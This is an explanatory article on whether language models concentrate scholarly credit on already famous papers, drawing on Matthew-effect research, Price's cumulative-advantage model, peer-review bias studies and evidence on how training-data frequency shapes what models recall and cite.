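# Do language models concentrate credit on already famous sources?

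## What it means for a model to concentrate credit

Many people now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whom to read. When answering questions about research, these models often name a paper, an author or an institution. Naming a source gives it credit, because the reader takes it as support for a claim, as worth some time, as an expert, or as the origin of an idea. Sociologists of science have long held that people give eminent scientists more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether language models do the same, and whether they do it more than people do.

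Suppose two laboratories independently work out the shape of the same protein and publish within weeks of each other. A well-known professor at a rich university runs one of them. The other is a young group that few people in the field have heard of. A student asks a chatbot for a source on the protein, and the chatbot names one paper.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identifies 1,611 such races in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. The archive hides each entry until about the time of publication, and in every race each team deposited its work before the other's became visible. When a high-reputation lab published before a low-reputation one, it received 65 percent of the pair's citations. When the low-reputation lab published first, it received only 46 percent. The winners were not strictly random, but Hill and Stein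 found them very hard to predict from what they knew about the teams.

How a chatbot would divide the credit depends a good deal on the student's exact question and where the model got its answer.

### What the user asks for

A user who asks for a reference needs a source that supports a statement. Either of the two protein papers would work, so an answer that names the famous one is correct. Any unfairness would show only across many answers.

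Recommending what to read first or which expert to consult calls for judgement. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) notes that people increasingly use models to recommend scholars, which shapes who is seen as an expert. Standing can be a legitimate part of the request, and someone who asks for the most cited paper on a subject should get it. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It finds no bias when the user asked for highly cited work, but does when the user asked for the paper that best addresses a question and prestige changed the answer without the user knowing.

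Who originated an idea is, at least in principle, a historical fact, and dates and documents can often settle it. If one lab alone made a discovery, a model that gives that lab all the credit every time a user asks is accurate, but if two labs made it independently, leaving out the unknown one is an error.

### Where the answer comes from

With no search tool and no list of papers in the prompt, a model has to recall sources from what it learned in training. Training adjusts a very large set of numerical weights until the model predicts its training text well. The model has no catalogue of papers to consult, so it writes a reference as it writes any other sentence, fragment by fragment, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The same process can produce a plausible author, journal and year for a work that does not exist, which is called a hallucinated citation. The young group can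 get credit this way only if its paper left enough of a trace in training for the model to name it.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested recall without search in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of each of 10,000 published papers, and asked it for as many references as the paper had.

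In selection, the model chooses among candidates that someone else supplies. Jinadu and colleagues put ten papers into each prompt and asked for the best one. The prompt gave each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and citation count, along with its authors' institutions and h-indices (an author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each). In this task, the young group's paper is already in the prompt, so the model can choose it even if it rarely appeared in the training data. Selection is the easiest of these tasks to experiment on because the experimenter controls everything the prompt shows about each paper.

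In live search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns results, and the model reads some of them and composes an answer. The engine's ranking determines what can be cited, and the model then does something close to selection. Recall may also affect the query, since a model that associates the protein with the famous professor can include the professor's name.

Developers have good reasons to prefer outside sources to a model's memory. *OpenScholar* (2024), which introduced a search-based system for scientific questions, reported that models without search often failed to produce correct citations. Even when the cited papers were real, their abstracts mostly did not support the claims. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of systems that generate text with evidence, counted 126 approaches that retrieve outside sources when answering and 25 that rely on the model's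 knowledge.

A finding about one kind of task may not hold for another, so an audit of memory and an audit of search can produce different results and both be correct. For example, a model could recall only the famous protein paper but still pick the obscure one when it has both abstracts to compare.

### Four claims, and the evidence each one needs

The sentence "models concentrate credit" can mean at least four things, and people often slide from one to another.

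Concentrating credit can mean giving most of it to a few sources, whether or not they are famous. A researcher can show this just by asking a model many questions and counting the names in its answers. A model that sent every student to the same little-known paper would concentrate credit completely. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a selection test that removed signs of fame. They took 120 real papers on a single machine-learning technique, all with between 50 and 500 citations, to exclude both obscure work and classics. They then invented new author names, shuffled the years and hid the venues and citation counts. If credit is still concentrated in such a test, visible signs of fame cannot be the reason.

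Concentrating credit can also mean giving it to people and papers that are already famous. Measuring this requires a record of their standing from before the model answered, such as citation counts or an institution's rank. A model can favour famous work without giving most of the credit to a few sources, for example by spreading its answers evenly over the thousand best-known papers in a field.

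A stronger claim is that credit is more concentrated in a model's answers than in people's. Testing this requires comparing the model with people on the same task. The result is called amplification if the model's answers are more concentrated, and reproduction if the two are equal. For example, if a model answered questions about the protein races that the famous lab had won, naming that lab about 65 percent of the time would roughly reproduce the human split, while naming it 90 percent of the time would amplify it.

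The last claim is that fame, not the quality of the work, causes the credit. It is the hardest to establish, because good work makes people famous. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the sociologist Robert K. Merton stated that any proof must compare contributions that are "identical or at least much the same". He thought independent discoveries of the same thing came close, and the protein races are a modern example. With models, a researcher can run an experiment by keeping the title and abstract fixed, changing the status cues (the author, venue, institution and citation count), and checking whether the model's choice changes. Jinadu and colleagues define authority bias as the probability that a model's recommendation changes when only the status cues change.

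Under that definition, a changed choice may not favour the more prestigious paper, so the direction has to be checked separately. Models also usually generate text with some randomness, so some choices would change between runs even if nothing in the prompt were swapped. The method can test only cues that appear in a prompt. When a model writes from memory, it draws on a famous name and content that it learned together during training, so the name cannot be swapped on its own. The claim about cause is therefore much easier to test for selection than for recall.

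### Two measures of concentration

The top-decile share is the fraction of all citations that goes to the most cited tenth of the papers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, takes in the whole distribution. Write s₁ for the first paper's share of the citations, s₂ for the second's, and so on. Then

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If ten papers share 100 citations equally, each has 10. The top tenth is one paper, so the top-decile share is 10 percent. The HHI is 10 × 0.10² = 0.10.

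If one paper instead receives 55 citations and the other nine receive 5 each, the top-decile share rises to 55 percent and the HHI becomes 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325.

The HHI is the chance that two citations drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, go to the same paper. Its inverse is the number of equally cited papers that would give the same HHI. For the uneven list, that is 1/0.325, or about 3.1 papers.

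The HHI can rise while the top-decile share stays the same. Suppose the leading paper stays at 55, a second paper gets the remaining 45, and the other eight get nothing. The top-decile share is still 55 percent, but the HHI rises to 0.505.

Economists use the same index for markets, usually with percentages instead of fractions, which makes the numbers 10,000 times larger. In an example on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market score 2,600, or 0.26 on the scale above. The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) describes ten manufacturers with equal market shares, which score 1,000. They correspond to the even list of ten papers.

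### Why a measure needs a baseline

These numbers can only be judged high or low against what chance would produce. Even a model with no preferences would give the top tenth of papers more than 10 percent of the citations, because some papers would happen to be shown and picked more often than others. In the test by Alemohammad and colleagues, each of 120 prompts showed a random 30 of the 120 papers and allowed at most ten citations. A perfectly even spread would give an HHI of 0.0083. When the researchers simulated a chooser that picked at random from the same lists, the HHI was 0.0091 and the top tenth of papers received 15.6 percent of the citations.

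The top-decile share expected by chance also depends on the size of the sample. On a subset of 53 prompts, where luck evens out less, the indifferent chooser's share was 18.7 percent. In a later stage, the pool had grown to 1,440 papers while the number of citations stayed about the same, and the indifferent chooser's share reached 29.1 percent. A model with a share of 25 percent would be well above chance in the first setting and below it in the second.

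Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, describe a related problem in the study of human citation. They simulated a literature in which each new citation was always 64 times more likely to go to a given superstar article than to a given weak one, while the numbers of articles and citations grew as they really had from 1996 to 2014. Measured inequality fell even though citing habits stayed the same. When they corrected real data for this effect, most of the apparent decline in citation inequality disappeared. A before-and-after comparison of HHI values that doesn't account for growth in the literature can therefore suggest a change in behaviour that never happened.

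Indifferent choice is the right baseline for testing whether models concentrate credit at all, but not for testing whether they do so more than people. The field as a whole is also the wrong baseline for that second question. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, compares the citation counts of the papers the models named with the median for the field, and describes the gap as amplification. In the ten-paper example, the median paper has 5 citations. If a model copied references at random from human lists, more than half of them would be to the paper with 55 citations. Its median reference would then have 55 citations, eleven times the median for the field, even though the model had matched human practice exactly. A comparison with the field can therefore show that models favour prominent work, but not that they favour it more than people do.

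Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's references with each paper's own human-written reference list. They could not match many of GPT-4o's references to real papers, which left its lists shorter than the human ones, and a shorter list may include only the best-known works. The researchers therefore also ran the comparison after shortening each human list to the same length as GPT-4o's, keeping its most cited entries.

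The choice of people to compare with also matters. Alemohammad and colleagues gave part of their selection task to eight domain experts and pooled the choices. Pooling partly cancels out the experts' individual tastes, whereas a model's preferences stay much the same from prompt to prompt. The comparison seems fair if the worry is about a whole field consulting one chatbot where it used to consult many colleagues. It is less fair as a test of whether a model is more partial than any one person. The pool was also not very mixed, because a single expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts.

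## How credit accumulates among human scholars

Since the 1960s, sociologists and physicists have studied how people distribute credit. They have good theories of how a few sources end up with most of the credit, but fewer experiments on whether fame is the reason. The experiments cover tasks as different as citing a paper, reviewing a manuscript and awarding a grant, and the effect of fame varies a lot between them.

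### Merton and the famous name

The phrase "Matthew effect" comes from Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly complained that, as one physicist put it, the world "tends to give the credit to [already] famous people".

The laureates saw credit go to the better-known scientist mostly in two situations. When a famous scientist and an unknown one wrote a paper together, readers remembered the famous name. When two scientists made the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually got the main credit. Early in his career, one laureate was irritated when a famous physicist got the credit for something the laureate had also worked out. Later he suspected that he was himself getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton gave this testimony some weight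 because it came from people who benefited from the pattern and had no reason to complain about it.

Merton's explanation starts from the fact that nobody can read everything. One study he cites found that any one chemist read only about 0.5 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers therefore use cues such as the author's reputation to decide what to read. In a study of psychologists, the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of their reading choices. People are more likely to read a paper by a famous author, and they read it more carefully, so they get more out of it. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thought it was unfair to unknown scientists but possibly useful to science, because it brings some important work to notice quickly. The philosopher Michael Strevens later argued that some of the extra credit is deserved.

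Merton distinguished this from a second process, cumulative advantage. Recognition brings scientists money, equipment and good students, which help them do better work and earn more recognition. Six American universities produced 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69 percent of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. Through this process, famous scientists may in fact produce better science, even if early luck put them in a position to do it.

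Merton admitted in 1968 that the evidence was thin. He told the story of a manuscript by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh from which Rayleigh's name had somehow been left off. A committee of the British Association rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. But Merton wrote that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behave this way. He also proposed comparing the citations of scientists of unequal rank who had made the same discovery. Hill and Stein did roughly this with the protein races more than fifty years later.

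### Price's rule

In 1965, Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, noticed that most papers receive few citations and a handful receive a great many. His paper *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) described a mathematical process that would produce this pattern.

In Price's model, papers appear one after another, and each new paper cites some of the earlier ones. An earlier paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number of citations it already has, plus one. Without the "plus one", a new paper, which starts with no citations, could never get its first. Price suggested thinking of publication itself as a paper's first citation.

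If one paper has 1 citation and another has 9, their weights are 2 and 10, which add up to 12. The first paper then has a 2/12 chance, or about 17 percent, of getting the next citation, and the second has a 10/12 chance, or about 83 percent.

If the leader gets that citation, the weights become 2 and 11, and its chance of getting the next one rises to 11/13, about 85 percent. If the other paper gets it, the weights become 3 and 10, and the leader's chance falls to 10/13, about 77 percent. The leader's chance rises more often than it falls, but each fall is larger, so the average over both outcomes is still exactly 10/12. On average, then, Price's rule preserves an existing lead without widening it.

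The rule can still give one of two equally good papers a large lead by chance. Suppose both start with no citations and a coin toss decides which gets the first. That paper then has a weight of 2 against 1, so it is twice as likely to get the second. After ten citations, all eleven possible splits, from 10–0 to 0–10, are equally likely. In four of them, or 36 percent of the time, one paper has at least nine of the ten citations. If a coin toss decided every citation, that would happen about 2 percent of the time.

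Price noted that, unlike Merton, he kept only the first half of the verse from the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more, and those who have not lose even what they have. In Price's version, a paper that nobody cites this year keeps its weight, and its share of the total shrinks only because other papers gain weight.

With many papers, the result is a power law. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, gives the solution. If each new paper cites m earlier papers on average, then among highly cited papers the fraction with exactly k citations is proportional to

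k^−α, where α = 2 + 1/m

For m = 10, α is 2.1. Papers with 200 citations are then a little less than a quarter as common as papers with 100, and the same ratio holds for each further doubling. The formula has no upper cutoff, so a few papers should have enormous totals.

The rule also implies that early papers should collect very many citations, because they start with few competitors and then keep their lead. Newman checked this on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks, a field that took off in physics in the late 1990s. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations, while the second tenth, which appeared only a little later, averaged 26. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) found a similar pattern in pairs of physics papers, one led by a man and one by a woman. The earlier paper in a pair tended to have more citations, whether a man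 or a woman had led it.

A good number of late papers on networks, however, received far more citations than the first-mover effect predicts. Newman took their success as a hopeful sign that scientists pay some attention to what papers contain. Papers on adult neural stem cells showed no first-mover effect at all, probably because they belonged to a larger and older field.

Price's formula fits recent data about as unevenly. In *The backbone of science*, Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) measured the tails of the citation counts in five fields and found values of α between 2.25 and 3.10. In their network-science data, the average paper cites about 4.8 others in the set, so the formula gives 2.2, close to the measured 2.33. For gravitational waves the formula also gives 2.2, but the measured value is 3.10, so very highly cited papers are much rarer than the formula predicts.

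### Reproducing a lead and amplifying it

Raising each weight in Price's rule to some power before comparing the two papers shows the difference between reproduction and amplification. A power of 1 leaves the rule unchanged. A higher power exaggerates the difference between the papers, and a lower one shrinks it.

| Power | Weight of the paper with 1 citation | Weight of the paper with 9 citations | Leader's chance of the next citation |
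|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 31.62 | 92% |

These powers are illustrative, not estimates of how any person or language model behaves. Suppose that human authors follow Price's rule and that each of three chatbots follows one of the powers in the table. All three name the leader more often than its rival, so an audit that tested only whether they favour well-cited work would give the same result for each. Yet only the third amplifies the human pattern, and the first spreads credit more evenly than people do, even though it names the leader more than twice as often as its rival.

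Small differences in the power can have large effects if the process runs for long enough. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, 2000) analyzes a simplified literature where each new paper cites one earlier paper. When the power is exactly 1, the citation counts follow a power law. Below 1, extreme counts are rarer. At any power above 1, a single paper eventually receives a citation from nearly every other paper. These results assume that every citation follows the same rule. If only some authors took their references from a chatbot that used a power of 1.5, the outcome would depend on how many did and on how the others chose theirs.

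The power that describes human authors is also hard to determine. Krapivsky and colleagues studied 783,339 papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations. That maximum fits a power of about 0.86, but it also fits a slightly adjusted version of the rule with a power of 1. They warned that powers between about 0.8 and 1 produce distributions that are difficult to tell apart. The shape of the citation counts is therefore a poor guide to whether scholars reproduce existing leads or slightly shrink them.

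### Copied references

Price did not explain why scholars would cite in proportion to past citations. One possible reason is that they defer to famous names. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) proposed another reason, that scholars copy references from each other's papers.

Repeated misprints are evidence that some scholars copy references from existing lists. One well-known physics paper from 1973 had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained an error in the volume, page or year. Those 196 citations contained only 45 different errors, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. It is much more likely that one person mistyped that number and others copied the reference than that dozens of people made the same mistake independently.

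Mistakes in citations give a rough estimate of how many authors consulted the original paper. If 45 authors made their own mistakes and the other 151 repeated someone else's, then about 45/196, or 23 percent, consulted the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated this calculation for twelve famous physics papers and got values from 11 to 58 percent. Their combined estimate was 18 percent, and they concluded that authors copy some 70 to 90 percent of citations.

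The researchers tested several objections. Some misprints are easier to make than others, so a few could recur by chance, but even an error that accounted for one misprint in fifty would have appeared about 4 times, not 78. Some authors had repeated their own earlier mistakes, and allowing for this raised the estimate for the 1973 paper from 23 to 29 percent. Some errors came from the citation database. Of 88 misprinted references that the researchers checked against the original articles, 16 were correct in the articles.

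A harder problem is that copying a reference doesn't prove that the author never read the paper, since many people read an article and then paste the reference from somewhere handy. Simkin and Roychowdhury conceded that they could not rule this out. Their method also requires papers whose citations contain enough misprints to count, so all the evidence comes from very famous papers.

Copying produces cumulative advantage without anyone intending it. A paper with nine citations is on nine reference lists, so a copying author has nine times as many chances of coming across it as a paper with one citation. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's simplest model, an author picks five papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with a probability of 0.14. An existing paper's chance of a new citation is proportional to 1 plus 0.14 times its current citation count, so a paper with 50 citations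 is eight times as likely to get the next one as a paper with none. This is Price's rule with a larger head start for new papers.

Of about 18,500 papers from the journal *Physical Review D*, 44 had at least 500 citations. If citations had been distributed purely at random, the chance of any given paper getting that many would have been about 1 in 10^500. In the copying model the chance is 1 in 420, which comes to 44 papers, even though no paper in the model is better than any other.

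Simkin and Roychowdhury chose the values 5 and 0.14 because they fit the same data, so the match is less impressive than it looks. It shows that copying could produce this distribution, but it doesn't rule out a role for merit. The simple model also makes the oldest papers the most popular, whereas real papers usually receive fewer citations as they age. A later version fixes this by assuming that authors start from recent papers.

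Jeong and colleagues have some evidence that copying is not the main source of fame. They had a language model go through papers in five fields and pick out the references that had supplied a key idea or method, which were roughly a fifth of the total. In four of the five fields, citation counts had a heavier tail among these key references than in the full lists, and the most cited papers were mostly the same. If copying were the main source of fame, one might expect the casual references that authors add for form's sake to be the most concentrated. The evidence is only suggestive, because two similar prompts led the language model to choose rather different references from the same papers, and deleting references at random often gave much the same distribution.

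The copying theory shows that credit can concentrate without anyone being impressed by a famous name, because an author who copies references may know nothing about the people in them.

### Is famous work simply better?

Well-known papers may be well known, and still cited, because they are good. The usual statistics can't rule this out. According to *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citation, researchers often infer cumulative advantage when papers with many past citations gain many new ones. But a paper that is just very useful would do the same. An eminent name may also be a fairly good guide to quality, since many of Merton's laureates said they threw away papers that did not meet their own standards.

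In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2012; published in a journal in 2014), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang used appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to separate fame from quality. The institute appoints leading American life scientists as its investigators, a major honour that brings a large research budget. The budget might improve a scientist's later papers but can't improve those already in print, so the researchers looked at whether the older papers began to receive more citations after the appointment.

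To estimate how the same papers would have fared without the appointment, the researchers matched each Hughes investigator's paper with one by a scientist who had won other prestigious prizes early in their career. The paired papers came from the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, listed the two scientists in the same author position, and had nearly identical citation records up to the appointment. This gave 3,636 pairs.

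Across all the pairs, the appointment made little difference. Citations to the Hughes papers rose slightly above those to the comparison papers in the first year, and then the gap gradually closed. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed hardly any gain. Papers from the year just before it received about three extra citations in the first year after the appointment. Over ten years they received 24 more than the comparison papers, which averaged 68. That would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile, an effect Azoulay and colleagues described as relatively small but meaningful.

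Among these recent papers, the gain was about twice as large for those in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer topics and for scientists who were younger or less eminent when they were appointed. Readers seem to have relied on the honour mainly when they had little else to judge a paper by. The honour adds little to a paper that has been out for several years, because it already has its own record.

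The selection panel may have chosen some scientists because of their latest papers, in which case part of the gain could reflect promise that the matching missed. Everyone in the comparison group had also won a prize, so the study measures only the effect of going from distinguished to very distinguished. The difference between a star and a complete unknown could be much greater.

The same paper shows how easily a study can overstate the effect. When the researchers compared papers written after the appointment and matched only the scientists, the Hughes investigators had a clear and lasting advantage. Requiring the papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of that advantage.

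### Reviewers who can see the name

Peer review allows a more direct experiment, because an editor can hide the author's name from reviewers. Reviewers see the name in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, compared the two systems at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Two single-blind reviewers, who could see the authors' names, and two double-blind reviewers, who could not, assessed each of 500 papers. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. A paper by a famous author with a 50 percent chance of a favourable recommendation under double-blind review would have had about a 62 percent chance under single-blind review.

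This is probably the best-known experiment of its kind in computer science, though *The role of author identities in peer review* cites published concerns about its design and statistical methods. Other studies had similar results. *The present and future of peer review* describes a comparison of abstracts for a medical conference, in which single-blind reviewing favoured prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. But the conferences were not randomly assigned a reviewing system, so they may have differed in other ways.

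Some experiments find much less status bias. One is *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, which covered a range of disciplines. It also describes an earlier experiment in which 899 American professors of public health each rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' affiliation from a poor country to a rich one made the professors more willing to pass one of the four on to others. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and the change had no detectable effect on how strong the professors thought the evidence was. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* gives some reasons for the disagreement: controlled experiments are hard to arrange, so there are few of them, and each tends to cover a single journal or conference.

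The largest effect comes from an experiment with a single paper. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked some 3,300 researchers to review an economics manuscript for a journal. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, had written it with his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. The invitation named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5 percent agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7 percent when it named neither and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua.

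People who agree to review a paper because a laureate wrote it may already be inclined to like it. The researchers therefore took the reviewers who had accepted without seeing a name, and randomly gave them the same text with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw Inoua's.

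That is a very big difference, and quality can't explain it. But it comes from one manuscript and one pair of authors with an unusually wide gap in status, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary papers. The task matters too. Unlike an author deciding whether to cite a ten-year-old paper, a reviewer of a new manuscript has no citation record or published reaction to go on. Azoulay and colleagues found that status counted most under this kind of uncertainty.

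### Grants and early luck

*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) tests the part of Merton's theory that concerns resources, using a Dutch programme of grants for early-career researchers. Reviewers score the applications, and those above a cut-off are funded. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly the same scores, so which of them got the money was close to random.

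Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers. Only part of this gap came from the winners' greater success when they applied again. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* explains that winners had more resources to put into further applications and that some losers stopped competing. Such a gap could arise even if later reviewers were fair.

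More money doesn't necessarily mean more influence. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* followed applicants in the United Kingdom and found that an early grant led to more research income but no other difference in academic output across the whole sample. However, women who won a grant gained in citations compared with women who did not.

Some evidence even points the other way. *Early-career setback and future career impact* considers the possibility that an early failure pushes people to work harder, or drives out the less determined. Among scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health, those who narrowly missed an early grant were more likely to disappear from the system. But those who stayed later published work with more impact, on average, than the narrow winners. Early luck clearly compounds in funding, but whether it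 compounds in citations is much less certain.

### Has citation become more concentrated?

If success attracts success, one might expect citations to bunch more and more over time. Researchers disagree about whether they have.

James Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, used a database of 34 million articles to study how citations changed as journals put more of their back issues online. He found that authors cited newer work and that their citations went to fewer articles and journals. He suggested that people browsing in print come across things they were not looking for, while people searching online follow links and quickly arrive at whatever their colleagues already agree on.

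Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009) replied in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* that citations were spreading over more papers. They counted the citations that papers received in their first two and five years. Every measure they used showed the spread, including the HHI, the share of papers cited at least once, and the share of papers needed to account for 20, 50 and 80 percent of all citations.

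Evans estimated the effect of online access, while Larivière and his colleagues described the overall trend. Online access could have somewhat narrowed the range of work cited while other changes, such as longer reference lists, widened it more.

Counting citations by scientist rather than by paper gives a different result. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global Citation Inequality Is on the Rise*, linked 26 million papers to more than 4 million authors. The most cited 1 percent of scientists held 14 percent of all citations in 2000 and 21 percent in 2015, partly because they co-authored more and more papers.

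Credit can concentrate on a few scientists even while citations spread out among papers. Suppose a scientist has one paper with 100 citations, and ten years later has five papers with 40 citations each. The scientist's total has doubled, but it is now spread over five papers. A language model could likewise name a wide range of papers and still give most of the credit to a small group of authors.

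The growth of the literature makes the trend for papers even harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues showed that growth alone can make citations look less concentrated, which may explain some of the spreading that Larivière and his colleagues saw. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, compared fields as they grew and found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, a larger share of its citations goes to already highly cited papers. They suggest that scholars who face more new work than they can read rely on papers that everyone in the field already knows.

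## Why often-mentioned work is easier for a model to recall

How well a language model can recall a paper depends heavily on how often its training text mentions that paper, and highly cited papers come up most often. A model may therefore fall back on well-known papers even though it trains on far more text than any scholar could read.

### From training text to a reference

A language model processes its training text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training slightly raises the probability of the one that actually came next.

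In the example of the two laboratories that worked out the same protein, suppose 5,000 training documents cite the professor's paper and five cite the young group's. Training on each of the 5,000 adjusts the weights in the same direction, making the professor's surname more likely after a sentence about the protein and the paper's title more likely after the surname. The young group's paper leads to only five such adjustments, which training on other text may largely undo. The model may recall only a surname and a rough topic for the young group, or nothing at all.

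When a student asks for a source, the model is likely to begin the reference with the professor's surname, and it can then easily complete the rest. If it happens to begin with the young group's surname, there may be no very likely continuation, and the model can invent a plausible title and journal. How often a paper is mentioned therefore affects both whether a model names it and whether the model gets the details right.

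### Evidence from factual questions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested the link between frequency and recall in models whose training text is public. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest model they tested, BLOOM (176 billion parameters), answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did.

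People who had the relevant background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all the documents they had counted for a sample of questions, about 30 percent of one training set, and trained a smaller model from scratch on the rest. Its accuracy fell a lot on questions that had originally had many documents but changed little on those with few, because the original model already did badly on them. This is good evidence that appearing in more training documents makes a fact easier to recall, at least for trivia and models of that period.

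Newer models store many more rare facts than older ones but often fail to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But when they answered ordinary questions without first reasoning step by step, they could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 points in recall. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

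The young group's paper could therefore be in the weights and still never come up when a student asks for a source. Pasting in part of the abstract might help the model recall it. But developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so a paper with five citations may well be missing from the weights altogether.

### Citation counts and invented references

For *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), Niimi's longer analysis of the same references, reports that 15 were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some details wrong, and 17 did not exist.

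Niimi gave each reference 2, 1 or 0 points on this scale and split the list at the median of 818 citations. The more cited half averaged 1.245 points and the less cited half 0.725. The gap between real papers is probably smaller, because the comparison covered all 100 references, including invented papers, which have no citations. If all 17 invented papers fell in the less cited half, the real papers there averaged about 1.09.

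The result for real papers alone is more convincing. The logarithm of a paper's citation count had a correlation of 0.75 with the similarity between GPT-4.1's version of the reference and the true one. Above roughly 1,000 citations, the model reproduced most references almost word for word. Niimi puts the start of this range at 1,248 citations, but that is the count of the least cited paper in the near-perfect group, so another sample could easily give a different number. The prompt also required structured data with no explanation. The model could leave uncertain fields blank, but it had no natural way to indicate that it could not recall a suitable paper.

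A model can learn some parts of a reference from fewer repetitions than others. Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Accuracy for co-authors and journals started to improve only at about 1,000 citations, and accuracy for the year showed no relation to citations. Niimi's explanation is that titles and first authors also appear in ordinary prose and web discussions, while the other details appear mostly in reference lists.

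These errors can move credit between people. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer wrote a paper, cited 3,143 times, on a design called the Switch Transformer. GPT-4.1 gave the right title but left out Fedus and Zoph, listing Shazeer first and then four people who had not written the paper. Shazeer also co-wrote the famous 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mistake resembles what the laureates complained about, that readers remember the famous co-author, but one example can't establish a pattern.

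Models can also confuse similar papers. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors with a nonexistent review of generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images. Goodfellow's group wrote two well-known papers with nearly the same title, and other people have reviewed the subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes a related effect, in which popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge.

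### How reproduction can become amplification

Even a model that has learned human citation habits perfectly can amplify them, depending on how the software chooses from the model's probabilities.

Suppose people who need a source for some claim cite paper A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and a model has learned exactly these probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the software favours the likelier options. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

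share of A = 0.5^(1/T) / (0.5^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T) + 0.2^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the three numbers become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They add up to 0.38, and A's share is 0.25/0.38, or about 66 percent. By convention, the software always picks the most likely option at a temperature of 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
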